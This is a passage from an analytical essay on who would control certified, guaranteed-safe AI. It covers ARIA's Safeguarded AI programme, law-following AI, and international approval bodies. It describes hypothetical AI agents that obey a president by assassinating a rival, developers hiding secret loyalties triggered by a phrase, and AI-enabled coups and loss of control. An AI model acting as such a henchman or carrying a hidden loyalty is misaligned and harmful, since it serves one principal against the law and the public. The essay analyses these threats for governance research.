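*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls agents of this kind "AI henchmen". They are loyal to their principal, the person they act for, and obey the law only when doing so serves that person. In one of the paper's scenarios, set in 2032, a president facing a close election orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

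Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse the wider danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Developers could hide a loyalty to themselves inside systems that other people deploy.
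- A few insiders could have exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design.

Certification should help with hidden loyalties. A tester looking for a secret trigger phrase has to guess it, but a proof can cover every possible input, including a phrase that only the developer knows. The proof helps only if the specification forbids the behavior that the phrase would trigger.

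Open loyalty to a leader is different, because in that case the certificate helps the plotters. It can reassure conspirators who distrust each other, just as it can reassure rival governments. Three generals who plan to share power could write the terms of their bargain into a specification, and each could confirm that the AI will keep to it.

Dalrymple's thesis acknowledged that the programme's machine-learning work, if successful, would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce accidents. He wanted that work done in a secure environment, with strict non-disclosure agreements and measures against leaks. He expected the team to protect most of its inventions as trade secrets, but the checking tools would be open to everyone.

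Keeping the tools secret is a reasonable way to limit misuse, but it divides power unevenly, because anyone could check a certificate while only the holder of the tools could readily produce one. The holder decides who can take part if it keeps the tools to itself, but sharing them would also give them to people who will write bad specifications.

Supporters of certification can reply that every method of making AI follow instructions has the same defect, since a despot would also welcome an uncertified AI that reliably obeyed. This is correct, so the argument is a reason to prefer uncertified AI only if the lack of assurance itself protects people. It does to some extent, because a general who is 90% sure that his robots will obey may not risk a coup that he would attempt if he were 99.99% sure.

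### Would law-following AI fix it?

A more constructive reply is to write limits on power into the specification. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially in government, should refuse illegal orders from the people they serve. Anyone deploying such an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. They point out that human agents already work under this rule, since an employee has no duty to follow an unlawful instruction. Corporations do too, in a way, because the law grants charters only for lawful purposes and courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law.

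The proposal also answers Lazar's "who" question better than most, because the limits would come from laws that a legislature passed and that courts could interpret. Dalrymple's programme funded O'Keefe to work on law-following AI, alongside teams studying deliberation and social choice.

O'Keefe and colleagues think engineers no longer need to translate laws into formal code, because an agent built on a language model can read a statute, look up cases and consult a lawyer when the answer is unclear. Legal scholars used to assume that such translation was the only way for software to follow the law, and many were sceptical for that reason. O'Keefe and colleagues would even allow an agent to run some legal risk. Their approach is more practical but much harder to certify, because "do nothing illegal" is not a mathematical statement about the world until someone has defined "illegal" for every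 situation the agent might meet.

The two approaches could still be combined. A developer could prove that an agent always submits its plans to a separate legal-checking model and stops if that model rejects them. The guarantee would cover the connection between the two systems, but the legal checker's interpretation of the constitution would still rest on testing and trust.

Crimes that depend on a state of mind are a further problem, because a verifier cannot easily test for intent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways around this, including a separate list of offences for AI agents that omits the mental element. A false statement made to obtain someone's property would then count as an offence regardless of the agent's state of mind. Such offences would be far easier to put into a specification.

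The content of the law may also be inadequate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but damaging when AI takes them at superhuman speed or scale. For example, large numbers of AI agents might learn to get around rules designed to stop human traders from manipulating markets.

A limit on power protects people only if the person it limits cannot remove it. A ruler who writes the specification will leave out any clause telling the AI to refuse illegal orders, and a ruler who controls the legislature can make the orders legal. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect a market for AI agents that will break the law for their users, because every legal constraint makes an agent less useful to its user in some way. They therefore want agents in high-stakes settings to be legally required to follow the law. Enforcing that requirement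 takes an authority that can stop non-compliant agents from running.

So the argument about bad specifications counts against certification itself, though less heavily than it first seems to. Good governance can keep one programme from certifying a tool of repression, but a government could still copy the method and certify such a tool itself.

### Who owns all the certified systems?

Staged deployment limits what any single approval grants, but critics can answer that nobody is then responsible for what the approvals grant in total. Under Dalrymple's plan, teams could own the certified applications they make, and the domain models behind them, as ordinary private property. A power grid could be certified whether or not its owner also runs the port.

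One company could own three certified systems. Its grid controller may cut power to any district for up to two hours a month, its port system may hold any cargo for three days, and its payment system may freeze any account for a day while it checks for fraud. Each limit seems tolerable on its own, but the company could use all three powers against one town in the same week, just before the town council votes on the company's contract, and every system would still meet its specification. Because the council would know this, the company could usually influence the vote without using them.

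Lazar's idea of scope explains how three modest powers over different parts of people's lives can add up to a large one. He also describes how a very small influence on each person can become a large influence on the whole group. Suppose 10 million voters are evenly divided and an AI news service raises each voter's chance of voting for its owner's party by a tenth of a percentage point. A per-person limit would probably miss so small an effect, but on average it would move 10,000 votes and change the margin by 20,000.

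The risk of ordinary accidents also adds up across domains. If 200 systems each have an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of violating their specification, the chance that at least one does is about 2%.

Dalrymple's plan partly addresses this problem. He wanted world models from different fields to work together, so that a model of an epidemic could show how a lockdown changes demand on the power grid. An approving body could use a joint model to write a joint specification that limits the total disruption all systems under one owner may cause in any district, or caps the combined risk of the 200 systems.

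A specification can also limit what owners can do with their systems. It might require that the choice of which district loses power never depends on a message from the company's management. Computer scientists call this kind of property noninterference and have proved it for some real software. This requirement would remove much of the threat against the town council without anyone having to define abuse of power.

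Ownership is harder to capture in a specification. A company can buy its rival's certified port system without changing any code, so the proof stays valid while the balance of power shifts. Owners can also raise prices or refuse to serve a customer, which are business decisions that a controller's specification may not cover. Competition authorities review mergers for reasons like these, and an approving body could review changes of ownership too by making each approval lapse when the owner changes.

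The objection is therefore mainly to a programme that stops at separate certificates. It does not show that certificates are harmful, since one conglomerate could own just as many uncertified systems. But the remedy conflicts with supporters' promise of narrow specifications that people could accept without agreeing about politics. How much infrastructure one company may own, or how large a share of a country's news it may supply, is a political question even if the answer is written in mathematics.

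### The last stage looks like the plan it was meant to replace

The plan always had aims beyond grid controllers and clinical trials. In Dalrymple's most ambitious version, one eventual use of certified AI is to defend humanity against rogue AI well enough to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He argued that it would then be safe to release the full potential of superhuman agents.

A defence of that kind may have to act on people who never agreed to it. If it stops rogue AI by finding and disabling dangerous systems, it must be able to monitor other people's data centres and shut them down. Whoever writes the specification has to define "rogue". The defence also has to be kept stronger than anything it might face, which probably means that nobody else can be allowed to build a stronger AI in the meantime. By Lazar's measures, such a defence would have about as much power as one system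 could have.

The certificate could limit mistakes, but even a very strict limit would allow some. Suppose the system checks a million large AI installations every day and wrongly flags an installation in one of every 10 million checks. It would shut down about 36 harmless installations a year. If it also caught five truly dangerous ones, nearly nine in ten of its shutdowns would be mistakes. The owners of the harmless installations, perhaps in countries with no part in running the defence, would need someone to appeal to.

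Expiry dates offer less protection for a global defence than for other applications. A power grid can go back to human operators when permission lapses. If permission for a global defence lapses, people again face the danger they built it to counter, so any vote on renewal would take place under that threat.

Supporters have two good answers. First, even if the outcome looks similar to that of a pivotal act, the process differs. Dalrymple wanted the main players to agree to the restricted path, whereas a team planning a pivotal act intends to surprise them. Second, by the last stage, approving bodies would have years of experience with smaller systems, and the defence would have a specification that outsiders could criticise. Still, an agreement among the few governments and companies able to race does not mean that anyone else has consented.

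The other answer is that defence need not involve attack. Dalrymple's thesis also mentions building up "large-scale civilisational resilience". Hospitals and power companies could replace vulnerable software with code that engineers have proved secure, and DNA suppliers could screen orders for dangerous sequences. Each organisation would protect itself, and none would need the right to enter another's data centre. If these measures are enough, the resemblance to a single-team plan mostly disappears.

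Whether defensive measures are enough depends on how much easier attack is than defence. Secure software does not stop a rogue AI from bribing an employee, and voluntary screening does not stop a supplier who refuses to screen. Yudkowsky argued for a pivotal act because he thought weak and gentle measures would fail. If he is right, supporters must either add a system that can act by force, which brings back the objection about power, or admit that their plan leaves in place the danger that single-team plans are meant to remove.

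This argument is an objection to the claim that certified deployment can do everything a pivotal act would do while leaving power spread out. It doesn't apply to certification in general, because a programme can certify AI for power grids and hospitals without building a global defence.

### The power to delay rivals and exempt oneself

A body that decides whether AI systems may run can favour some companies without ever issuing a false certificate, for example by reviewing their products faster. If a product would sell for 18 months before a newer one replaces it, a six-month review takes away a third of that time, while a one-month review for a favoured company takes away about 6%. Both reviews may follow the same rules and reach the right answer.

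The gate's operator can use risk thresholds just as effectively to exclude competitors. Suppose the operator also sells a grid controller with a violation risk of 8 in 100,000, and its only competitor's controller has a risk of 12 in 100,000. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would give the operator a monopoly, while a limit of 2 in 10,000 would allow both controllers. Since the acceptable level of risk is a value judgement, the competitor could not prove that the stricter limit was wrong.

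The operator also has discretion over when the rule applies. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle how they apply to a concrete case, so someone has to interpret and rank them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the people who rate AI answers during training to judges whose rulings nobody scrutinises. It warns of "alignment-washing", in which this unscrutinised process creates a false sense of ethical compliance.

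Certification has an advantage on this point because a proof checker does not interpret anything. But people still have to decide whether a software update counts as a new system, or whether a company that uses an AI only internally has deployed it.

That last decision may matter more than any other. Requiring approval for release does not restrict what a developer does with AI before release, when only the developer has access to it. Such exclusive access is the third danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Guaranteed-safe AI makes the problem worse in one respect. In Dalrymple's workflow, the AI models that help people write specifications and world models stay at roughly human level, but those that search for proofs and train controllers may be strongly superhuman. The verifier guards against these models being untrustworthy, but not against the people who run them, who could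 ask the same models to plan a cyberattack.

Supporters can answer much of this with ordinary rules. The approving body could publish every specification, with the date and reason for each change. It could set deadlines for reviews and publish how long each applicant waited, so that a favoured company would stand out. The law could bar the approving body from selling AI systems and require approval for internal use too, including use by the approving body itself and by the government. If there were several approving bodies, a delayed applicant could go to another. Someone would have to enforce these rules, and in some other industries the regulated companies or the government have come to steer the regulator. But these are failures of administration that a well-run certification scheme could avoid.

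Publication is useful mainly for exposing favouritism. It would have shown the competitor that the limit fell between 8 and 12 in 100,000, which is a suspicious place for it, but it would not have given the competitor any power to change the limit.

Supporters also reply, with good evidence, that deployment without certificates already leaves a few developers in charge. Lazar observes that when OpenAI restricts what its models will do, it presents this as aligning them with human values, but it is also governing its users, who have no recourse. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that crowdsourcing, training on human ratings and training on a written constitution all lack political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree about the output. A developer that publishes a specification and lets others check the proof is at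 least easier to hold to account than one that does neither.

When certification is voluntary, a company can go without a certificate, its customers can decide how much they care, and nobody gains a veto. But a voluntary scheme does not restrain reckless developers, nor does it give competing developers any assurance about uncertified systems. To do what its supporters want, certification has to be compulsory, at least for dangerous systems, and somebody must be able to refuse permission. Today a developer usually cannot stop its competitors from releasing their own AI. Whoever runs a compulsory scheme has that power over all of them, and good procedures can restrain or divide the power but cannot remove it.

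## One international gatekeeper or several independent approving bodies

Some researchers would have an international body approve or refuse AI systems, so that no company or country could run the scheme for its own benefit. Others would license several independent bodies, because anyone who took over a single body would gain all of its power.

### Designs for an international body

Dalrymple's "global assurance mechanism" is the design closest to certified deployment. Governments would check each other's certificates without a central office, but they would still have to agree on the norms and on which systems need a certificate. Dalrymple proposed no procedure for reaching either agreement.

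Yoshua Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) concerns defending humanity against rogue AI, the most dangerous use of advanced AI. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would divide this work among nonprofit laboratories in several democracies. Governments would provide most of the money but not run the labs. The labs would share their advances with each other and keep them secret from everyone else, under rules against using AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the labs and set their safety standards. A separate, globally representative body would set standards for all countries, including those outside the network.

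Bengio wants several labs so that if a member country stopped being a democracy, or a lab accidentally created a rogue AI, the other labs would have AI of similar strength to resist it. He also warns that licensing can threaten democracy, because the people who control the few permitted labs could become dangerously powerful.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose far more centralisation in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. A treaty would make MAGIC the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatories would order cloud-computing companies to block all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations. They would also stop exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out or break the rules. Narrow AI, such as software that reads medical scans, could continue as before.

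MAGIC's researchers would first try to build provably safe systems that match existing AI. They would then expand capabilities slowly, and stop if they could not prove the next system safe. Hausenloy and colleagues mention the open agency model, the forerunner of Dalrymple's plan, as one example of a safer design. They think such designs cannot compete with ordinary AI that has more computing power, so they want to ban that AI.

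In effect, this is a single-team plan sponsored by governments. MAGIC would both build advanced AI and judge whether it was safe. All members would share benefits such as new medicines, but Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that only a narrow group of those who join the ban take part in the most advanced research. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) presents MAGIC as democratic oversight, in which innovation goes ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" have found it safe and beneficial. How democratic that is depends on which leaders decide and what happens when the experts disagree with them.

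*A Narrow Path* (2024), from ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti founded, proposes that countries first pass national laws preventing anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states, and only afterwards pursue transformative AI under human control. The plan includes a joint research project called GUARD, which one reader on LessWrong compared to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors. By June 2026, Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* was calling for a prohibition. Governments might accept a ban more easily than a joint project because they wouldn't have to trust whoever runs the laboratory, but somebody would still have to define superintelligence.

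Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would put enforcement inside AI chips, with a secure processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure monitoring what each chip does. Dalrymple and Ammann helped to develop the idea in a series of reports published in 2025. Onni Aarne and James Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of agreement. In one, the hardware would produce evidence that other countries check. In the other, it would automatically enforce an international set of rules and accept changes to them only with the required cryptographic signatures. If nine governments each held a signing key and a change needed seven signatures, any three governments could block it, and any seven could change the rules for chips everywhere without sending inspectors.

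The clearest voting rule is in the agreement described in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*. The United States and China would initially make up an Executive Council that acts only unanimously. A technical body would track chips and evaluate AI models, and the council could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could change key thresholds alone, but only for 30 days. The council would also approve "challenge inspections", so on a plain reading either country could block an inspection of its own data centres.

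| Design | Who writes the rules | Who votes | Who can veto | How the rules are enforced | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple's global assurance mechanism | The parties, by agreeing on norms | No voting rule | No veto rule | Parties check each other's certificates | No exit rule |
| Bengio's network of labs | An umbrella organisation for the labs, and a global body for all countries | No voting rule | No veto rule | Funding terms and governance rules for each lab | No exit rule |
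| MAGIC, from Hausenloy and colleagues | Signatory states, by treaty | No voting rule | No veto rule | National bans on large training runs, and export controls | No exit rule, but countries outside lose access to AI chips |
| *A Narrow Path* | National legislatures, then treaty institutions | Left to the treaty | Left to the treaty | National bans, then international oversight | Left to the treaty |
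| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | The parties that agree on the chips' rules | Holders of the signing keys | Any group large enough to withhold the required signatures | Chips produce evidence or block forbidden work | Chips may go on enforcing the last rules they accepted |
| MIRI's agreement | The Executive Council, with a technical body for definitions | Initially the United States and China | Either of them | Chip tracking, model evaluations and inspections | A country that leaves would probably lose access to the coalition's chips |

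Most of the designs are much more specific about enforcement than about votes or exit. That is understandable in early proposals, but votes and exit give people some power over a body that can enforce its decisions on them.

Deciding how easily countries can leave a treaty is a dilemma. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A treaty on AI could make leaving much harder by controlling chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would deny countries outside the treaty any AI chips or chipmaking capacity that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. But a country that stays only because its data centres would otherwise stop working has not really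 consented.

### Consent of states, or a say for everyone affected

International bodies usually get their authority from treaties. A government signs the treaty, its legislature ratifies it, and the body can then bind the country. Such a body has a better claim to decide than a self-appointed laboratory. But governments often consent on behalf of people they never asked, and if a council had only two member countries, its decisions would still affect the other 191 members of the United Nations.

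A gatekeeper that gives every country a vote must decide how much each vote counts. Rufo Guerreschi's *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* proposes an assembly that initially weights votes by population and GDP. If the two factors counted equally, China would have roughly 17% of the votes, the United States 15% and India 11%. If only population counted, the American share would fall to about 4%. With one vote per country, each of the three would have about 0.5%, the same as Tuvalu. The countries that make most of the world's advanced AI would be unlikely to accept equal votes, but a formula that satisfied them would give many affected people almost no influence.

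An alternative is the all-affected principle, under which people should have a say in decisions that affect them. It is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what the body may approve. A body that approves grid controllers for one region mainly affects that region, whereas one that may also approve geoengineering affects everyone. The voters cannot be identified until the body's powers are set, but under this principle they should also have a say in setting those powers.

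The philosopher Robert Goodin avoids the circle by assuming that any body might decide anything, so nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. He admits this is wildly impractical. Terry Macdonald, in *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, starts instead from the institutions that already govern people's lives, including states, companies and charities. Researchers can study whom these institutions affect. She then asks where a seat would help each affected person advance their interests, alongside others who share enough of those interests.

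The nearest institution is often the wrong place to give affected people a say. Macdonald argues that when companies consult communities harmed by their operations, the result is commonly little more than public relations, because the company cannot or will not serve those communities' interests. A new regulator, or a joint process with governments and charities, may be more useful to the community. Her main example is land disputes in the palm oil industry, but the same reasoning applies to certification. If a grid controller leaves a family without heating, the family would probably gain more from a seat on the regional approving body than from a place on the manufacturer's customer panel or one of eight billion votes in a global assembly.

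On this view, an approving body may exclude some affected people, but not from a place where they could effectively pursue their interests. MAGIC would exclude most of its members from such a place, because the important decisions would happen inside a laboratory where they had little or no role.

Macdonald also counts everyday behaviour as political participation. People help decide how powerful institutions become when they comply, stall or put their money elsewhere. A global scheme enforced by chips would remove much of this influence, because a country could protest against a rule but could not quietly ignore it. From a safety perspective, that is the purpose of the scheme, since a rogue developer could not ignore the rule either.

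Macdonald accepts that her approach, which starts from existing institutions, can preserve the injustices built into them. For example, a poor country that wants cheap, uncertified AI might share too few interests with a safety body's other members to gain much from joining. Her test could then allow the body to exclude that country, even though the body's rules would affect it more than most. Requiring state consent would at least give the country a chance to refuse. Neither standard is enough on its own for a body with global powers, and Macdonald's works best when different bodies handle different problems.

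### Several approving bodies

Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects many overlapping institutions for AI, some with universal membership, some restricted to small groups of like-minded states, and some that include companies and civil society. Supporters of plural approval would go further and let several bodies do the same job.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government sets the outcomes it requires and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer must buy regulatory services from one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government audits them and can withdraw a licence. For example, a legislature might limit the annual risk to each person from a grid controller. One regulator might then require a formal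 proof, while another might rely on simulations and a backup system.

This division is attractive for certified deployment because the public authority decides how much risk people should bear, and specialists decide how to show that a system meets the limit. Few civil servants would need to write formal specifications.

A government cannot judge regulators by results when the harm is rare. To be 95% confident that a type of system causes a disaster less than once in 10,000 years of operation, the government would need to observe about 30,000 system-years without one. With 100 such systems running, that would take 300 years. The government would therefore have to assess the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

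Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a related but less strict proposal by Fathom, an American nonprofit, for a government-authorised market of independent verification organisations. These would assess AI for child safety, data privacy, controllability and other outcomes. If a developer passed, courts would presume that it had met a heightened standard of care unless somebody proved otherwise. Fathom expects developers to take part for clearer liability, easier insurance and a market advantage. It compares the scheme to Underwriters Laboratories' safety marks for electrical products.

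Because these rewards are voluntary, a verification organisation could not keep a developer's rivals out of the market or stop a reckless developer that was willing to forgo the rewards. The market that Hadfield and Clark describe is compulsory, so the several approving bodies in it would act as gatekeepers.

### No single body to seize, but more places to shop

Supporters of having several approving bodies argue that nobody can seize the whole scheme by taking over one of them. Whether that makes the scheme safer depends on how many approvals a developer needs. Suppose there are five bodies, each with an independent 10% chance of being improperly controlled, and the honest ones always judge correctly.

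| Approval rule | Chance that captured bodies can let a dangerous system through | Chance that captured bodies can block a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| A single body decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five can approve | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 41% |

A regulatory market normally works like the second row, since the developer chooses its regulator. This protects very well against a body that delays rivals or refuses them unfairly, the last danger that critics of certification raised. But it makes dangerous approvals about four times as likely as with a single body. Requiring three approvals out of five would greatly reduce both risks but would mean paying for more reviews. The figures also hold only if the bodies are independent. If the same few AI companies provided most of the income of all five, one commercial pressure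 could weaken them all at once.

When developers can choose their approver, a regulator that earns fees from them has a reason to be quick and undemanding, even if nobody bribes it. Formal certificates help somewhat, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on which regulator checks it, but regulators can still accept different world models. If one requires a power grid model to include the kind of freeze expected once every 200 years and another requires only the kind expected once every 50 years, the developer of a fragile controller will go to the second.

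Developers can also choose a country with looser approval rules. *Keep the Future Human* observes that a company can generally get around a local ban on developing a technology by moving. This matters less for a grid controller, which has to operate where its customers live, so their government can insist on stricter approval. But a company could run a hacking system from a permissive country and harm people anywhere.

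Governments could make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient regulator by assigning regulators at random and paying their fees from a common fund. They could also have an international organisation certify countries instead of individual systems such as grid controllers or medical devices. The organisation would check whether each country's regulator met a minimum standard, and participating countries would restrict AI trade with those that failed.

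Some limits, however, need to be tracked internationally. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could pause development that posed unacceptable risks. An article in TIME suggests that regulators could allow more general AI if its developer showed that the risk of losing control of it was below about 0.002% a year. One system just under that limit seems tolerable, but fifty independent ones would have about a 3% chance of at least one loss of control over thirty years. If ten countries approved five each, no regulator would have approved more than a tenth of that risk.

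The best compromise is probably a short list of international rules, with national or private bodies deciding everything else. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, suggests copying the response to the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed then on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system, and left other banking rules to each country. The binding rules it proposes would apply only to AI above a threshold of computation and capability, and would cover loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) similarly suggests no international coordination for low-risk AI, common licensing standards for riskier systems and the strictest conditions for the most dangerous.

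Under this compromise, people keep more control over systems that mainly affect them, and a developer cannot avoid the most important limits by moving. The compromise leaves open who should set the threshold. If governments set it too high, dangerous systems would escape the shared rules, and if they set it too low, the international body would gradually become the single gatekeeper the compromise was meant to avoid.

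### What happened with the atom

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a US proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, inspect for violations and license less dangerous uses. Only this authority would do the dangerous work, on everyone's behalf, much as MAGIC would for AI.

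Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement. The Soviet Union rejected this, since it expected to lose most votes in a body full of American allies. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing weapons first. At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

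Both disputes could easily recur with AI. The leading country will want to keep its best models until inspections work, and its rivals will suspect that the inspections exist to preserve its lead. The unanimity rule in MIRI's agreement avoids Baruch's mistake of asking a great power to give up its veto, but it also prevents the body from acting against either founding member without that member's consent. If certificates let a country prove compliance without revealing its system, they might ease one old Soviet fear, that inspection would be a cover for spying.

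The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was a more modest institution. Its board has 35 members. Thirteen hold seats reserved for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22. No board member has a veto. When the board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it can refer the case to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006 by 27 votes to 3. The Council's five permanent members can then veto any action, which is the problem Baruch tried to solve.

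The IAEA inspects nuclear material and publishes safety standards, but national regulators decide whether a reactor may operate. The IAEA therefore lacks the approval power that many AI proposals need from an international body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) keeps this division. National regulators would assess and approve AI, and an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor their work. A non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips, building on existing export controls, would support the agency.

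The nuclear precedent is somewhat encouraging. Rival states joined the IAEA during the Cold War, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else, and their failure to disarm still causes resentment. A similar agreement on chips could permanently privilege the countries that lead in AI today.

The nuclear system is also in poor condition. *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe* (Ballawar, 2026) records that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended that May without consensus, for the third time in a row. NTI's *Risky Business* reports the more hopeful view that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's legal commitments remain in force and that four weeks of negotiation among 191 countries have value.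 Even so, persuading rivals to accept new inspections is harder when their older agreements are lapsing.

### Would rivals join now?

In the second version of ARIA's thesis, from May 2026, Ammann concludes that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". Ammann also notes that AI has advanced faster than expected. Governments might still agree eventually, but after the systems they wanted to control are in use. ARIA now concentrates on making society more resilient, which individual organisations can do without a treaty.

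Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026) describes a Strategic Foresight Group study, which found that the United States, China, the European Union, India, Brazil and several others were adopting increasingly complementary approaches to the most severe AI risks. In July, all 193 UN members took part in a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first AI forum to bring them all together with companies and civil society, but the United States sent only working-level officials. At another UN summit on AI that year, the head of the International Electrotechnical Commission told Tech Policy Press that consensus had become much more difficult in a more fragmented world (*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on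 AI*).

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have started talking about AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set out no way to verify compliance. The two governments held further talks on AI in September and November 2026.

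These talks are a reason not to be completely pessimistic, because regular contact could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding and might build some of the trust that inspections need. But the two governments have not publicly agreed on a specification, a common test or a right to inspect. A more informative sign would be agreement on one narrow certificate, such as a proof that software for screening DNA orders always rejects certain pathogens. Both countries would benefit, and neither would have to expose its most capable AI.

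Less powerful countries have a different reason to join. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to a model with advanced hacking abilities in June 2026, and how Europe then lost that access. It argues for a multinational partnership. Countries in Europe's position have little to lose from shared control, because they do not control the leading models now. But their membership would not bind the companies that control those models unless the United States or China also joined.

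A smaller coalition could start without both powers. Bengio's network would begin with democracies and cooperate with a global standards body. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* criticises a similar proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, because it would restrict the technology to a closed group of states even though an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten everyone. A coalition with a large enough market could refuse to import AI services that lacked a recognised certificate, which would give foreign developers a strong commercial reason to comply. Their governments would then have to choose between losing that trade and accepting a specification they had no part in writing.

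## How the British Safeguarded AI programme planned its approvals, and why it dropped the plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the best-documented attempt to create a working institution for certified deployment. ARIA funds research and has no power to regulate, so it could not have decided which AI may run a power grid. But it committed £59 million to developing the methods behind such systems, and from early 2024 it published a series of plans for who would control the results. It had abandoned the most important of these plans by the end of 2025.

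### The gate becomes an adviser

The programme originally had three parts. The first would build open tools for writing world models and checking proofs. The second would train AI to help write the models, search for proofs and produce certified controllers. The third would apply both to problems such as grid balancing.

Dalrymple put the sociotechnical approval process in the machine-learning part of the programme, alongside the researchers whose work it would control. Its "go/no-go decisions" would have covered releases and publications as well as deployments, so stakeholders could have stopped the researchers from publishing an algorithm. The stakeholders would have used the safety guarantees from the proof search to judge whether the expected benefits exceeded the risks.

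Dalrymple gave much the same power to a second body in the same document. He wanted a single institution to do the machine-learning work, with a "diverse board" governing its decisions to publish code or release products. The board's sole mission would be to ensure that expected benefits "substantially exceed the risks", which is a stricter standard than the gate's. He did not say what would happen if the board and the stakeholders disagreed. The board would probably have won, since a board normally has legal control of its organisation, while a stakeholder panel has only the powers the organisation's rules give it.

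In August 2024 Dalrymple moved the deliberation work into the open-tools part of the programme and renamed it "sociotechnical integration". He reasoned that successful applications would need this work, and that several academic groups could do it in public while the machine learning stayed in one secure place. Formally, this strand still made the go/no-go decisions, but it is hard to see how a few social science teams on temporary grants, working outside the secure laboratory, could have vetoed what the laboratory released.

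Dalrymple's programme had dropped the decision-making role by October 2024, when it invited proposals for the strand. It offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months to design procedures that other people would use. A team might write a decision process for the machine-learning organisation to adopt in its bylaws, or "stress-test" the organisation's own proposed governance. The programme had originally planned for stakeholders to make release decisions. About fourteen months later, in April 2025, it described the strand's part in those decisions as "red-teaming", which means looking for weaknesses in the organisation's own process.

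This change can reasonably be defended on the grounds that academics with a grant do not represent the public, so a veto held by them would have been no more legitimate than one held by the board. But ARIA could have required the organisation to give a citizens' panel or similar body a binding vote, and it did not.

The £3.4 million was 5.8% of the programme's budget, or about 7.5% including a further £1 million that ARIA planned to spend on studying the effects on society. The machine-learning organisation was to receive £18 million, about 31%. The programme chose six deliberation teams, so the average grant could not have been much more than £570,000. The change of role is stronger evidence of the programme's priorities than these shares are, because deliberation is much cheaper than training AI and a bylaw giving stakeholders a veto would have cost almost nothing.

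### One non-profit, £18 million

When ARIA asked for expressions of interest in August 2024, it was looking for a single non-profit to do the machine-learning work (ARIA 2024). The full call from Dalrymple's programme followed in April 2025. ARIA would first share £1 million among up to five teams, who would spend three and a half months writing detailed plans. It would then make one award of £18 million. Teams without first-phase money could also apply for this award, and ARIA reserved the right to choose nobody.

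ARIA imagined the organisation as a secure production facility. Powerful AI would stay inside, and only narrow applications with mathematical guarantees would come out. Because of the risk of misuse, ARIA set conditions on who could hold these capabilities:

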